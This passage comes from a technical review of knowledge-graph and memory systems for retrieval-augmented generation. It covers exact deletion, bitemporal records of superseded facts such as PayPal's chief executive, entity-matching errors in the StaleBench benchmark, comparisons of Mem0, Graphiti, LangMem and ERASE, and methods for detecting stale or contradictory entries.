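Lightfoot avoids the problem by never storing text that combines several passages. It makes one language-model call per passage, which returns up to 12 entities and 12 facts, each fact with a short quotation as evidence. The system labels every name, description and fact with the passage it came from. Fixed rules then compute the rest of the graph:

- Two names of the same type refer to the same entity if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.92. Chains count, so if A matches B and B matches C, all three become one entity.
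- Entities of the same type whose names have a similarity of at least 0.80 get a synonym edge, however many such edges there are.
- A fact stays in the graph as long as at least one remaining passage states it.

To delete a passage, Lightfoot removes everything labeled with that passage and reapplies the rules to the affected entities. The graph depends only on the remaining passages, so the result is the same as a rebuild, and the order in which passages arrive does not matter. Deletion also clears the passage from caches and query logs and invalidates any topic summary that covered it.

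Allu tested this by comparing fingerprints of the graph after the deletion with fingerprints of a graph built from scratch from the remaining 10,262 passages. Both graphs used the same saved model output. They matched exactly, including all 92,608 facts and 63,514 synonym edges. The deletion took 14 seconds and required no model calls. An earlier version of Lightfoot had failed the same test because the two graphs differed by 12 entities and 340 synonym edges.

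HippoRAG2 also deletes without model calls, and it passed this test apart from tiny rounding differences. But it links each entity to at most 100 of its nearest neighbours. If an entity has 100 neighbours and one is removed, HippoRAG2 doesn't replace it with the next-nearest entity, as a rebuild would. Allu showed this with 160 invented passages about customer accounts with nearly identical names. After every fourth passage was deleted, HippoRAG2's graph had 7,558 synonym edges, while a rebuilt one had 8,123.

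On the same passages, Lightfoot wrongly merged 201 of 240 names into 73 entities, one of which combined 27 different accounts. The deletion was still exact, because a rebuild would have made the same mistakes. Allu added a rule that names containing different numbers never match directly, which corrected all of these errors.

To stay exact, Lightfoot can't use a language model to combine descriptions or to judge whether two names match, although removing that judge made no clear difference to retrieval. Without a limit, the number of synonym edges can grow with the square of the number of similar names, so 1,000 near-identical product codes could produce almost 500,000 edges. On factual questions, Lightfoot's answers were about as accurate as HippoRAG2's, but Allu didn't test broad questions about a whole collection, which are the main reason for having community summaries.

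The table compares the systems. Percentages in the cost column show how many tokens the ECT-QA update took relative to the original build.

| System | Additions | Corrections | Deletions | Does document order matter? | Cost of an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG | Update command | Needs a rebuild | Needs a rebuild | Yes, if it keeps old communities | 69% when it rewrites all summaries |
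| LightRAG | Merges nodes, edges and descriptions | Delete the old version, then add the new one | Rewrites affected descriptions; not checked against a rebuild | Yes | 28% |
| EraRAG | Rewrites the summaries above new chunks | No method described | No method described | Yes, by up to 22 points of accuracy | About 20 seconds for two chunks |
| HyGRAG | Attaches text to the most similar community | No method described | No method described | Slightly (1–2%) | A summary of the new text and one rewrite per layer above it |
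| Temporal GraphRAG | Adds dated edges and updates reports | Adds the new value but keeps the old one | No method described | Not tested | 27% |
| HippoRAG2 | Adds nodes and edges | Delete the old version, then add the new one | Matches a rebuild unless neighbour lists are full | Possibly, if neighbour lists are full | 26%; no model calls to delete |
| Lightfoot | Matches a rebuild | Delete the old version, then add the new one | Matches a rebuild | No | One model call per new passage; none to delete |

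## How can a system record that one fact has replaced another?

After an update, a knowledge graph may hold two edges for PayPal's chief executive, one naming Alex Chriss and one naming Enrique Lores, with nothing to show that the second replaced the first. To record the replacement, the system has to store when each fact was true. It also has to detect that the two edges describe the same position, and most of the errors occur in this second task.

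### Two periods for every fact

The usual way to store the dates is the bitemporal model, which records the period when each fact is true (valid time) and the period when the database holds it as true (recorded time). According to *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, database researchers described this distinction in 1985, and the SQL standard has supported it since 2011.

The table shows how an imaginary assistant might use it. The assistant reads PayPal's February announcement five weeks late, on 10 March, and assumes that Chriss stayed until Lores arrived on 1 March. On 2 April someone adds the report that Jamie Miller filled in, and the assistant corrects its record. (The example assumes that Miller took over on 3 February.)

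| Row | Chief executive | True from | True until | Recorded | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chriss | 2023 | No known end | 2025 | 10 March |
| 2 | Chriss | 2023 | 1 March | 10 March | 2 April |
| 3 | Lores | 1 March | No known end | 10 March | – |
| 4 | Chriss | 2023 | 3 February | 2 April | – |
| 5 | Miller | 3 February | 1 March | 2 April | – |

The assistant never deletes a row. When it changes its mind, it fills in the withdrawal date and adds a new row. Each query then needs two dates: v, the date the question is about, and r, the date whose state of knowledge should count. A row answers the query if

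true from ≤ v < true until, and recorded ≤ r < withdrawn

On 15 April, the assistant would answer four questions as follows:

| Question | v | r | Row | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is chief executive now? | 15 April | 15 April | 3 | Lores |
| Who was chief executive on 15 February? | 15 February | 15 April | 5 | Miller |
| Who was it on 15 February, as known on 20 March? | 15 February | 20 March | 2 | Chriss |
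| Who was it on 5 March, as known that day? | 5 March | 5 March | 1 | Chriss |

The last two answers are wrong about PayPal but correctly reconstruct what the assistant would have told a user at the time. As Rajah points out, an operator needs this reconstruction to explain a past decision that relied on the evidence available then.

The late report also shows why the old period must end on the date given in the news, not the date the system reads it. If the assistant had ended Chriss's term on 10 March, when it read the announcement, its record would have shown two chief executives for the same nine days.

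Many documents give no dates. Rajah's graph system stores a period for a relation only when the text gives one, and otherwise treats the relation as always valid. The operator supplies the order of the documents and lists relations that can't both be true at the same time, such as "ally of" and "enemy of". When a later document contains a relation that is incompatible with an earlier one, the system marks the earlier one as ended. Until then, an undated fact matches questions about any date.

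### Overwriting, marking invalid or keeping everything

*Less Context, More Accuracy* (Wang, 2026) describes Engram, a memory for AI agents that marks the old fact invalid and links the new one to it. If a user has left Tencent for Moonshot AI, Engram can still return the user's employer on an earlier date. Overwriting the old value is simpler and saves space, but the system can then no longer answer questions about the past.

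Marking an old fact as superseded, rather than overwriting it, also makes a mistaken replacement reversible. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) describes a memory system that filed a permanent allergy under a person's current state of health, where a passing cold then superseded it. Marking would hide the allergy from ordinary searches but keep the record that overwriting would destroy, so someone who noticed the error could restore it. However, a store designed never to delete anything needs a separate procedure for legal erasure requests.

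Murshed compared overwriting an old statement with marking it invalid in StaleBench, a benchmark for agent memories. When the system was good at recognising versions of the same fact, the two methods were equally accurate, but marking kept 995 statements and overwriting kept 467. When recognition was poor, marking ranked the current value first for 82.1% of questions, compared with 85.9% for overwriting. If the system wrongly marked a correct statement invalid, that statement ranked below its supposed replacement.

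A third option is to keep every version as it is and choose between them when a question arrives. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time is Not a Label*, do this with RoMem, which predicts from a relation's wording how quickly it tends to change. The prediction α is close to 1 for "president of" and close to 0 for "born in". RoMem rotates the vectors that represent a fact by an angle proportional to

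α × (date of the question − date of the fact)

so an old presidency turns out of line with a question about today while a birthplace hardly moves. This avoids the main fault of ranking by age, which buries old facts that are still true. On questions about time, RoMem gave two to three times the answer accuracy of the same retrieval pipeline without it, and it did no harm on conversations with few changing facts. But it only re-ranks what the pipeline has already found, and the old version can stay among the results.

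### Do two statements concern the same fact?

Before a system can mark an old fact as replaced, it has to match that fact with the new one. It may wrongly merge different facts, as with the allergy and the cold, or fail to match two versions of the same fact, which leaves both marked as current.

Embedding similarity is a poor guide to whether one fact has replaced another, because high similarity suggests that two statements are about the same thing but does not show whether they agree. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* found an average similarity of 0.81 for contradictions and 0.80 for rewordings of the same fact. The sample had only 22 contradictions and 32 rewordings, but the result has a convincing explanation. Changing a timeout from 1,800 to 3,600 seconds alters one number, while a rewording may alter most of the sentence.

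StaleBench measures how much matching errors hurt performance. Murshed took 892 facts from Wikidata that had one value at a time and changed at least once between 2010 and 2020, such as a player's team, a party's chair or a company's owner. Most had two versions, and some had as many as six. Each system received short statements about these facts in date order and then answered questions about the current values. Murshed used 424 facts for tuning and reported results on the other 468.

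Without matching, similarity search put the current value first for 46% of questions and an old value first for 53%. Keyword search put an old value first for 59%. Taking the two most similar statements and ranking the newer one first put the current value first for 92.5% of questions. The rate was 96.7% for facts with two versions but only 53.3% for the 45 facts with three or more, because the current version was often not among the two statements taken.

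Murshed then tested systems that match each new statement with the stored ones and overwrite the old version. In one condition, every statement used the subject's full name. In the other, the first statement used the full name and later ones used a short form if the name had one, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. The last two columns count the matching errors in the short-name condition. A system misses a match when it spreads one fact over several entries, and makes a false merge when it puts different facts in one entry.

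| How the system matches statements | Current value first, full names | Current value first, short names | Facts spread over several entries | Entries that mix facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact full name | 97.2% | 16.9% | 89.3% | 3 |
| Embedding similarity above a threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% | 55.3% | 98 |
| A language model decides | 84.6% | 45.9% | 52.4% | 10 |
| Similar spelling | 96.8% | 71.4% | 13.2% | 35 |
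| List of known short names | 97.2% | 77.6% | 6.6% | 25 |
| Perfect matching | 97.9% | 82.7% | 0% | 0 |

Exact-name matching fails because it recognises only the first statement about each fact, which is the oldest and the only one that uses the full name. The question also uses the full name, so the search retrieves that outdated statement. News articles also give a full name once and a surname after that, so a system that does well on full names could do badly on real text.

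Murshed gave the language model, GLM-4.6, the four most similar stored statements and asked it to identify which, if any, concerned the same fact. The correct statement was among the four 97% of the time with full names and 86% with short ones, so most of the model's errors were failures to match a statement it had been given. Murshed tried only one model and one prompt, and gave the model no list of names, so other set-ups may do better.

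Even perfect matching reached only 82.7% with short names, because the surviving entry might contain only "Ebrard" and a search for "Marcelo Ebrard" could miss it. Matching the name in the question as well, and looking up its entry directly, raised the spelling method from 71.4% to 83.1% and the list of short names from 77.6% to 91.2%, with no extra model calls.

These figures are optimistic, since the spelling method had a list of exactly the subjects in the test. With a list of 2,995 names instead of 468, it fell 28.6 points short of perfect matching, up from 11.3. The method can't match real nicknames, because no spelling rule links "VR46" to the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi. A list of aliases can, but someone has to maintain it, and it won't include newly founded companies.

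### Why the first result is not enough

A reader usually receives several results, and an old version further down the list can still mislead it. Murshed measures this with contamination@k, the share of questions for which the first k results contain both a current and a superseded version of the fact. A list with only old versions counts as uncontaminated, so the measure needs to be reported alongside how often the current version is present.

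To isolate the effect, Murshed compared two systems that return the same first result for all 468 questions. Both look up the name in the question and put the newest version first, but one stores every version and the other stores only the latest. The language models Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.6 then answered from the first five results. The arrows show what happened when the prompt also gave the year of each statement.

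| System | Current value first | Contamination@5 | Qwen correct, without → with years | GLM correct, without → with years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% → 95.9% | 61.1% → 95.7% |
| Newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% → 95.7% | 67.7% → 94.4% |
| Name lookup, every version kept | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% → 98.3% | 68.4% → 95.7% |
| Name lookup, latest version kept | 98.9% | 0% | 98.3% → 98.3% | 97.9% → 97.2% |

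Without years, the two name-lookup systems differed by 65.6 points with Qwen and 29.5 points with GLM, although a test that checked only the first result would rate them equal. Qwen was less accurate when the newer version was placed first than when plain similarity search was used.

Much of Qwen's loss comes from the order of statements in the prompt. Qwen tended to repeat whatever came last, and the prompt listed the best result first, so the old versions were closest to the question. When Murshed gave it two statements, it was right 85.0% of the time with the current one last and 31.4% with the old one last. GLM's accuracy changed little with order (63.7% and 59.2%), but it was right 98.7% of the time when it saw only the current statement. GLM's loss of about 30 points is probably the better estimate of how much contamination lowers accuracy when a prompt has no dates.

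### When the news arrives late

A system that overwrites usually keeps whichever version arrived last. StaleBench normally delivers facts in the order they became true, which suits this rule. When Murshed made the old version arrive last for 10% of the facts, exact-name matching fell from 97.2% to 87.5%. With half the facts in the wrong order, it fell to 48.6%. Contamination stayed at zero throughout. The reader received a single outdated statement with no sign of a conflict.

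Replacing a statement only if the incoming one has a later date fixes this. A version of the system that did so stayed at 97.2%, but it fell to 48.8% when Murshed shuffled the dates and left the order of arrival intact. An operator therefore has to know whether the dates or the order of arrival is more reliable. For a feed of live updates, it may be the order of arrival. For a bulk import of old files, it is almost certainly the dates inside them, if they have any.

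### Mem0, Graphiti, LangMem and ERASE

Murshed ran three widely available memory systems on 150 of the facts, along with a fourth method, ERASE, rebuilt from its published description. All four use a language model to decide what to do with a new statement:

- Mem0 compares the new statement with similar memories and can add, update or delete.
- Graphiti, the open-source engine behind the memory service Zep, stores facts as graph edges and marks an edge invalid when a new one contradicts it.
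- LangMem, from the software company LangChain, adds new memories and rewrites existing ones.
- ERASE retrieves the five stored facts nearest to the new statement and keeps, rewrites or deletes each one.

Qwen2.5-14B answered the questions in every case, without dates.

| System and deciding model | Current value in first result | Correct answers, full names | Correct answers, short names |
|---|---|---|---|
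| Plain similarity search | 46.0% | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Mem0 0.1.118, Qwen | 57.3% | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Mem0 2.0.11, Qwen | 48.0% | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Graphiti, default search, Qwen | 34.7% | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Graphiti, valid edges first, Qwen | 83.3% | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| LangMem, Qwen | 77.3% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| LangMem, GLM | 14.7% | 61.3% | 41.3% |
| ERASE, Qwen | 86.0% | 86.7% | 80.7% |
| ERASE, GLM | 95.3% | 98.0% | 81.3% |
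| Name lookup, latest version kept | 100% | 100% | 92.0% |

Graphiti's result is the most useful for operators. The system did the hard part well, marking 157 edges invalid where the data contained 179 replacements. But its default search doesn't use those marks, so it returns valid and invalid edges together. It put the current value first for 34.7% of questions, less often than plain similarity search. Sorting the same results so that valid edges came first raised this to 83.3%. The library has a validity filter, so operators using the default search can probably improve their results a great deal without rebuilding anything.

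Mem0 version 0.1.118 updated and deleted memories as new statements came in. Version 2.0.11 only adds memories, and it turned 329 statements into 857 memories. An operator who upgraded would have lost the automatic updates and deletions, even if they called the software in the same way as before.

The older version also revealed a flaw in a common way of scoring such systems, which is to check what original statement each memory's identifier points to. By this method, the older version ranked the current value first 91.3% of the time. Scoring the text itself gave 57.3%, because some updates had changed the identifier but left the old wording in place.

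The choice of language model mattered as much as the choice of system. With GLM, LangMem merged statements into career histories, such as a list of all a racer's teams with their years. It also added facts from the model's own training, and a quarter of its top-ranked memories mentioned years after 2020, when the test data ends. The reader model often gave a value that matched neither the current nor the old one in the data. Some of those answers may have been true by 2026, so the 61.3% partly reflects the benchmark's cut-off. Unsupported additions are still a fault in a knowledge base that has to cite its sources, even when they are true.

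ERASE did best, but its editing can remove facts entirely. When Qwen chose the edits, ERASE deleted statements about people the new statement didn't mention, and 13.3% of the facts had no version left in the results. With GLM, this fell to 1.3%. ERASE did worse on short names with either model because it can edit only the facts its search finds.

A simple matcher did better than all of these. Murshed also applied it to Mem0's output, matching names and keeping only the newest memory for each. Correct answers rose from 72% to 90% for the older version of Mem0 and from 62.7% to 99.3% for the newer one. The 99.3% figure overstates how well the method works, because the newest statement in this data is always the current one. Small differences in the table mean little because the test used 150 facts and a single reader. Later releases may also behave differently.

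### MemStrata's fixed rule

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, which comes from the developer of a product called MemStrata, argues that neither similarity nor a language model should decide when one fact replaces another. MemStrata breaks each statement into subject, relation and object, and then applies a fixed rule:

- If no current fact has the same subject and relation, it stores the new one.
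- If one exists with the same object, the new statement is a repeat.
- If one exists with a different object, it ends the old fact's valid period, links it to the new one and hides it from searches.

Statements that don't fit this form go to a fallback that uses similarity and a language model.

The test used 90 pairs of sentences about software. The sentences in each pair were identical except for one value, such as a renamed function or a new version number, and only their order of arrival showed which was newer. MemStrata answered 95% to 100% of the questions correctly, depending on the type of change, and plain RAG answered 20% to 43% correctly. But plain RAG often declined to answer. When the researcher made it answer, it got 63% to 85% right and gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% for MemStrata.

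The paper's claim that plain RAG, by design, can't avoid these errors holds only if the store keeps no dates. In StaleBench, readers were right about 96% of the time once they could see the years, even with a fully contaminated list.

The test sentences were also as easy to match as possible, since both versions named the subject and relation in the same words. The system applied the rule correctly to about 97% of them. On a set of messier sentences, extraction succeeded only about 44% of the time, and the developer set that benchmark aside as flawed. The rule is sound for facts with one value, but the system can't apply it to a fact it has failed to extract or has filed under another name.

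Many facts have several correct values at once. If a company appoints a second chief executive to serve alongside the first, a rule that keeps one value per fact would retire the first. Murshed repeated part of StaleBench with 2,904 facts, most of which had several correct values at some point. Even with perfect matching, a store that kept one value per fact returned 89% of the current values in its first five results, while a store that kept everything and ranked recent statements higher returned 94%. An operator has to list the relations that allow only one value, which vary by field.

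### Keeping a record of each decision

*TOKI* (Wang, 2026) counts two facts as contradictory if they have the same subject and relation, different objects and overlapping valid periods. By this definition, Miller's term contradicts row 2 of the PayPal table, which has Chriss in office until March, but not the corrected row 4.

Wang sorts the ways that working systems settle contradictions into four groups. A system can keep the latest statement, keep the one with the higher confidence score, wait for a person such as a clinician to choose, or apply a written rule such as a hospital's list of approved drugs. With each method, TOKI stores the chosen statement as a current row and the rejected one as an audit row. Ordinary searches leave out audit rows, but an auditor can read them.

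TOKI is designed to prevent three faults. First, a language model asked to judge the same contradiction twice may pick a different fact the second time. TOKI therefore saves every verdict, together with the exact prompt, model and settings, before it changes the store, and reads the saved verdict if the same case recurs. Second, two programs revising the same belief at once may leave it in a state that neither was meant to produce, so TOKI makes simultaneous changes to a fact behave as if they had happened one after another. Third, an overwritten fact may be impossible to recover, so TOKI uses the audit rows to keep it recoverable.

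Wang proves, within a formal model of database updates, that these measures work and that a system with a language-model judge can't guarantee consistent verdicts without such a log. Of the eight systems compared, every one with a language-model judge except TOKI allowed at least one of the faults. The measures guarantee a consistent record but not a true one, so a wrong verdict stays wrong each time the system reads it back. Wang doesn't claim that TOKI answers questions better than other memory systems, because the comparison was too small to tell.

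### Should the reader see edges or prose?

A system that keeps the history must also present it to the reader. Spencer tested memories on chats and emails about fictional people whose facts had known start and end dates. On questions about earlier values, such as what someone preferred before they changed their mind, 72 of 81 answers were correct with a memory that kept separate versioned edges, and 79 were correct with one that wrote the earlier value into the current record as a sentence.

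Spencer attributes the difference to showing replaced edges, which presents outdated values to the reader again. A sentence such as "Lores has been chief executive since 1 March; before that it was Miller" states the order, which the reader would have to work out from separate edges. But the difference is only seven answers, and the 81 answers come from 27 questions asked three times each. The memories also differed in how they wrote and retrieved facts. In the same study, a graph memory overtook a size-limited prose memory as the histories grew, because the prose memory had to drop old material. After nine weeks, the graph memory was correct 90% of the time and the prose memory 78%.

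Rajah's results suggest that the labels on the edges matter more than the format. With the same graph, the share of correct answers to questions about time in a benchmark of long chat histories rose from 49.6% to 88.1% when the prompt included each relation's valid period.

### Why dates help in one test and not in another

Adding a year to each statement nearly removed the harm from old versions in StaleBench, but dates alone made little difference in the stale-document poisoning study by Ahmed and colleagues, where models kept following expired advice. These results are consistent because the models in the two studies had different information to compare.

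StaleBench usually gave its reader models both versions of a fact. Given "2018" beside one team and "2020" beside another, a model only had to choose the team with the later year. Ahmed and colleagues supplied the old document alone, so the model had no newer date to compare it with. Murshed also tested this case in StaleBench. Models given only an old statement were never right when the year was omitted, and were right at most 0.2% of the time when it was included.

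In Ahmed's study, large models did not need a second document when a fact had a stated end date. End dates helped small models much less, so an operator using a small model should remove expired facts before they reach it.

Dates aren't always enough, even when both versions are present. In the HoH benchmark, outdated passages misled reader models that could see every date. Those passages came from Wikipedia articles, sometimes only a month apart, and the prompt included distracting text. StaleBench, by contrast, uses single-sentence statements at least a year apart, and its years show when a fact was true rather than when it was published.

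A bitemporal store can supply the end date that an old document lacks. If a search finds only row 4 of the PayPal table, the system can report that Chriss's term ended on 3 February, or look up who held the post afterwards. This works only if the system matched the new statement to the old one when the news came in. If the system missed the match, the old row still shows "no known end", and the reader has no reason to doubt it.

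## How can anyone tell that a knowledge base has gone stale or contradicts itself?

When a system fails to detect that one fact has replaced another, its answers don't show the error, so the operator has to look for it. The most common automatic check on a RAG system is little help because it compares the answer with the retrieved passages, not with the source or with what is currently true.

That check measures faithfulness. RAGAS, a widely used evaluation toolkit, has a language model split an answer into single statements and computes

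faithfulness = statements that the retrieved passages support / all statements in the answer

Suppose the only retrieved passage about PayPal's leadership dates from 2024. The answer "Alex Chriss is the chief executive" would score a perfect 1 because the passage supports its only statement. A reader model that instead named Enrique Lores, based on its training, would score 0.

Faithfulness scores can mislead in other ways too. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model given no passages scored 0.978, while the systems with retrieval scored about 0.90. The toolkit in that test checks for statements that contradict the passages, and without passages there was nothing to contradict. RAGAS can err in the opposite direction, by penalizing a system for reporting a gap in its store. A small pilot, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), found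 that RAGAS counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement.

### Changing the documents and watching the answer

Metamorphic testing checks software when nobody has a list of correct outputs. The tester runs the system, makes a controlled change, runs it again and compares the two results. For a RAG system, the tester usually changes the documents. The answer should change if the edit affects the fact in question and otherwise stay the same.

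The shop with the 30-day refund period makes a simple example. A tester asks how long customers have to return a purchase, gets the answer "30 days", and then tries several changes on a copy of the system. The results here are invented:

| Change to the policy | Correct response | Actual response | Passage retrieved | Test | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a paragraph about parking | 30 days | 30 days | Refund section | Pass | 1 |
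| Replace 30 with 14 | 14 days | 30 days | Old refund section | Fail | 1 |
| Replace 30 with 14 | 14 days | 30 days | New refund section | Fail | 0 |
| Delete the policy | No answer | 30 days | Old refund section | Fail | 1 |

Two of the three failures receive a perfect faithfulness score. The retrieved passage also helps locate the fault. If it is the old section, the index has not been updated, whereas retrieving the new section means that the reader model did not use it.

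Kim and colleagues ran tests like these with 11 kinds of change. Six add something to the text: unrelated sentences, on-topic filler without facts, fragments of code or data, garbled sentences, typing errors, or a statement that contradicts the document. Three merge, split or shift the chunks. The last two swap the embedding model or alter the number of chunks retrieved. The team also applied eight of the 11 to passages the system had already retrieved, which tests only the language model that reads them. With 19 tests per question and 300 questions from each of five datasets, they ran 28,500 altered cases.

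Four of the datasets contain questions about financial documents, with numbers as answers. The fifth, RepLiQA, has documents about invented people and places. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong without the documents and right with them in all ten trial runs.

The average violation rate was between 4.9% and 10.2%, depending on the dataset and on whether the change came before or after retrieval. Contradictory statements had the highest rates, from 11.5% to 27.6%, but harmless changes also caused errors. For example, the system was asked what obstacle a runner called Emily had faced in her marathon training. It first answered, correctly, that it was a minor ankle sprain. After the chunk boundaries were shifted, it answered that she had struggled to balance running with a full-time job. The default set-up gave the reader only one chunk, so a shifted boundary could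 easily remove the evidence. Systems that retrieve several chunks may do better.

The researchers then checked how well different methods detected wrong answers, using F1, which here combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of faults found:

| Method | RepLiQA | Financial datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic test | 0.927 | 1.000 |
| Best of four RAGAS metrics | 0.570 | 0.131–0.176 |
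| RAGAS faithfulness | 0.456 | 0.128–0.176 |

The perfect scores mean little because every test started from an answer known to be correct and the financial answers are single numbers. Under those conditions, checking that an answer is unchanged is the same as checking that it is correct. RepLiQA is the fairer comparison, although it also benefits from starting with correct answers. In ordinary use, the first answer may already be wrong, and a system that gives the same stale answer before and after an irrelevant change will pass.

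The study also omits the most ordinary kind of update, since none of its 11 changes overwrites or deletes a fact. The contradictory statement is added beside the original, and it isn't obvious what the system should answer. The paper faults the system in one example for ignoring the new statement, and in another faults a stronger model for adopting it. Each document change also came with a full re-indexing, so the tests couldn't reveal an update that had stalled halfway. An operator worried about staleness should overwrite a real value and send the edit through the normal update process.

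Kim and colleagues tried to repair the faults by retrieving three or five chunks instead of one, upgrading the reader to GPT-5.4, and having a language model re-rank the evidence. Of the 1,925 faults, 43.1% were repaired by at least one of these changes, but no single change repaired more than a third of the faults it was tried on. The share repaired by at least one change was 47% to 63% on the financial datasets and only 10% on RepLiQA.

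### Searching the whole store for contradictions

Metamorphic tests cover only the facts that someone thought to ask about. A search of the whole store can find contradictions that nobody suspected, but a large store has too many pairs of chunks to compare them all. A store of n chunks has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 5 billion for 100,000 chunks. At a thousand comparisons a second, checking every pair would take about 58 days.

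Most systems therefore compare only statements that are likely to concern the same thing. Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, did this for personnel policies. One of their collections, from a local government body, had 1,755 clauses and so about 1.5 million pairs. The search had four steps:

1. A language model adds a sentence to each clause explaining what it does and whom it covers. Out of context, "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could be about holidays or purchasing.
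2. The system finds the 25 most promising neighbours of each clause. To help it, the model invents a clause that would contradict the original, and the system favours neighbours that resemble the invention. About 31,000 pairs remain.
3. A small model, GPT-5 mini, discards pairs with no plausible conflict, leaving 490.
4. A stronger model reads each remaining pair with the five clauses on either side and gives a verdict.

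If the number of pairs grows proportionally to the number of clauses, a store of 100,000 chunks would require about 1.8 million comparisons in the third step.

In the last step, GPT-5.1 raised 5 false alarms instead of 29 with the surrounding clauses included, because the exception to a rule is often right next to it. It found 76 of the 100 contradictions that the researchers had planted. The models they tested found 82% to 94% of the contradictions within one document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents, which are the kind that arise when someone updates one policy and forgets a related one.

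Another approach is to extract facts and group them by entity and relation, so that "Aconcagua, elevation" brings together every height recorded for the mountain. This avoids a pairwise search, but the system can compare only the facts it has extracted and matched. In *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, González and Díaz (2026) recovered 34 of 40 selected facts and matched 24 of 27 records with their counterparts. At those rates, the system would miss about a quarter of contradictions at these two steps. The real share would probably be larger, because a person judged the matches more generously than the program's exact comparison would. González and Díaz work for a company that sells such a system, and their collections had at most 20 documents.

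Their test also found correct answers that rested on contradictory evidence. For example, the system gave the right speed of light, although another retrieved passage put it at 250,000 km/s. Checking only the answer would have missed the contradiction. Murshed's contamination@k measures the same problem for old and new versions, but someone has to label the versions first.

Checking each chunk before it enters the store is easier. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) compares each new chunk with up to 30 similar ones from other files. If a language model finds a conflict, the system holds the chunk back until a person decides which version to keep. For 860 chunks, this took 617 comparisons. Without the check, the answering model received an altered passage for 85% of the affected questions, compared with 18% with the check and a simulated user who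 always chose correctly. The share of correct answers rose only from 61.0% to 63.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain was small mainly because the answering model rarely repeated the altered values even without the check.

Most of the conflicts the model missed were between chunks identical except for one name or number. It detected the difference but classified it as unimportant. That is worrying because an old version of a document often differs from the new one in this way.

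### How many contradictions are there in Wikipedia?

Planted contradictions may be easier to find than real ones. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for real ones using CLAIRE, a system built at Stanford. CLAIRE takes one fact at a time and searches all of English Wikipedia for evidence against it. It can run several searches, look up unfamiliar terms and check whether two mentions of a name refer to the same person.

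The team drew 700 facts at random. CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 as contradictions, or 3.3% of the sample. Allowing for chance, the true share could be from 1.6% to 5.0%, plus any contradictions CLAIRE missed. In one contradiction from the project's dataset, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gives Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gives his birth date as February 1902, which would make him 34.

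| Search | Contradictions in the test | Flags that were right | Contradictions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sami and colleagues, local government policies | 100, planted | 94% | 76% |
| Sami and colleagues, university regulations | 50, planted | 88% | 86% |
| Zahweh and colleagues, PDF files | 221 pairs, planted | 95% | 79% |
| Zahweh and colleagues, Wikipedia passages | 190, real | Not measured | 67% |
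| Semnani and colleagues, random Wikipedia facts | Real, number unknown | 52% | Unknown |

The whole process would have caught even fewer, about 60% rather than 67%, because the similarity filter would have kept some of those pairs from reaching the language model.

Semnani and colleagues also built a test set of 478 facts, 41% of them contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia. CLAIRE's F1 score was 69.6 out of 100, while flagging every fact would have scored 58, so the program is better used to help people find contradictions than to identify them on its own. In a small trial, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools.

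More than half of the contradictions in the full dataset involved numbers, and many of those were off by one. The categories describe what the contradictions look like, not how they arose, so they don't show how many came from outdated text.

### Real contradictions and facts from different times

Many apparent contradictions are facts that were true at different times. CLAIRE reported false contradictions when facts had no dates, and González and Díaz warn that missing dates also distort their counts.

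Sami and colleagues count two rules as contradictory only if some situation falls under both and no single action can satisfy both. A leave policy for professors and a stricter one for temporary staff therefore don't conflict. For facts that change, this definition reduces to TOKI's test of whether the periods in which two statements are valid overlap. If they overlap only because one statement has no end date, adding the date fixes the problem. If neither statement has a date, a program can't distinguish a contradiction from a change, and a person has to check the sources.

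Simply telling a language model to consider dates is less reliable. Zahweh and colleagues gave a second checker four conditions: the same entity, the same period, the same attribute and incompatible values. The checker found 86% of contradictions when the new passage made one claim but only 52% when it made six, apparently because it checked only one of them.

A real contradiction needs correcting, but two versions of the same text from different dates may both need to stay. French finance laws amend the tax code every year, as *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) points out, and the right answer to a tax question often depends on the date of application.

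Contradictions between carefully maintained documents may be rare. Sami and colleagues found three in a university's published regulations and two in a US defence department personnel manual. Two of the university's policies, for example, name different forms for the same discrimination report. In the local government policies, they found no contradictions except those they had planted.

### Checking that updates arrive

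Searching a knowledge base for contradictions won't reveal that it is out of date if its outdated entries all agree. To detect that, an operator has to compare the knowledge base with information from outside it.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare content hashes with the source | Copies that missed an edit or deletion | Sources that are themselves out of date; chunks that failed to update after the system saved the new hash |
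| Plant a test fact and time its arrival | Slow or stalled updates | Faults that affect only other sources or file types |
| Compare a summary's date with its sources' dates | Summaries older than a document they draw on | New documents that nobody linked to the summary |
| Look up cited documents in a register of replacements | Answers that cite a replaced document | Replacements missing from the register |

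Hash checks can be run on a random sample of documents. If 300 randomly chosen documents all match their sources, the operator can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all documents in the store fail to match. Storing a hash with each chunk as well as each document would also reveal orphaned chunks.

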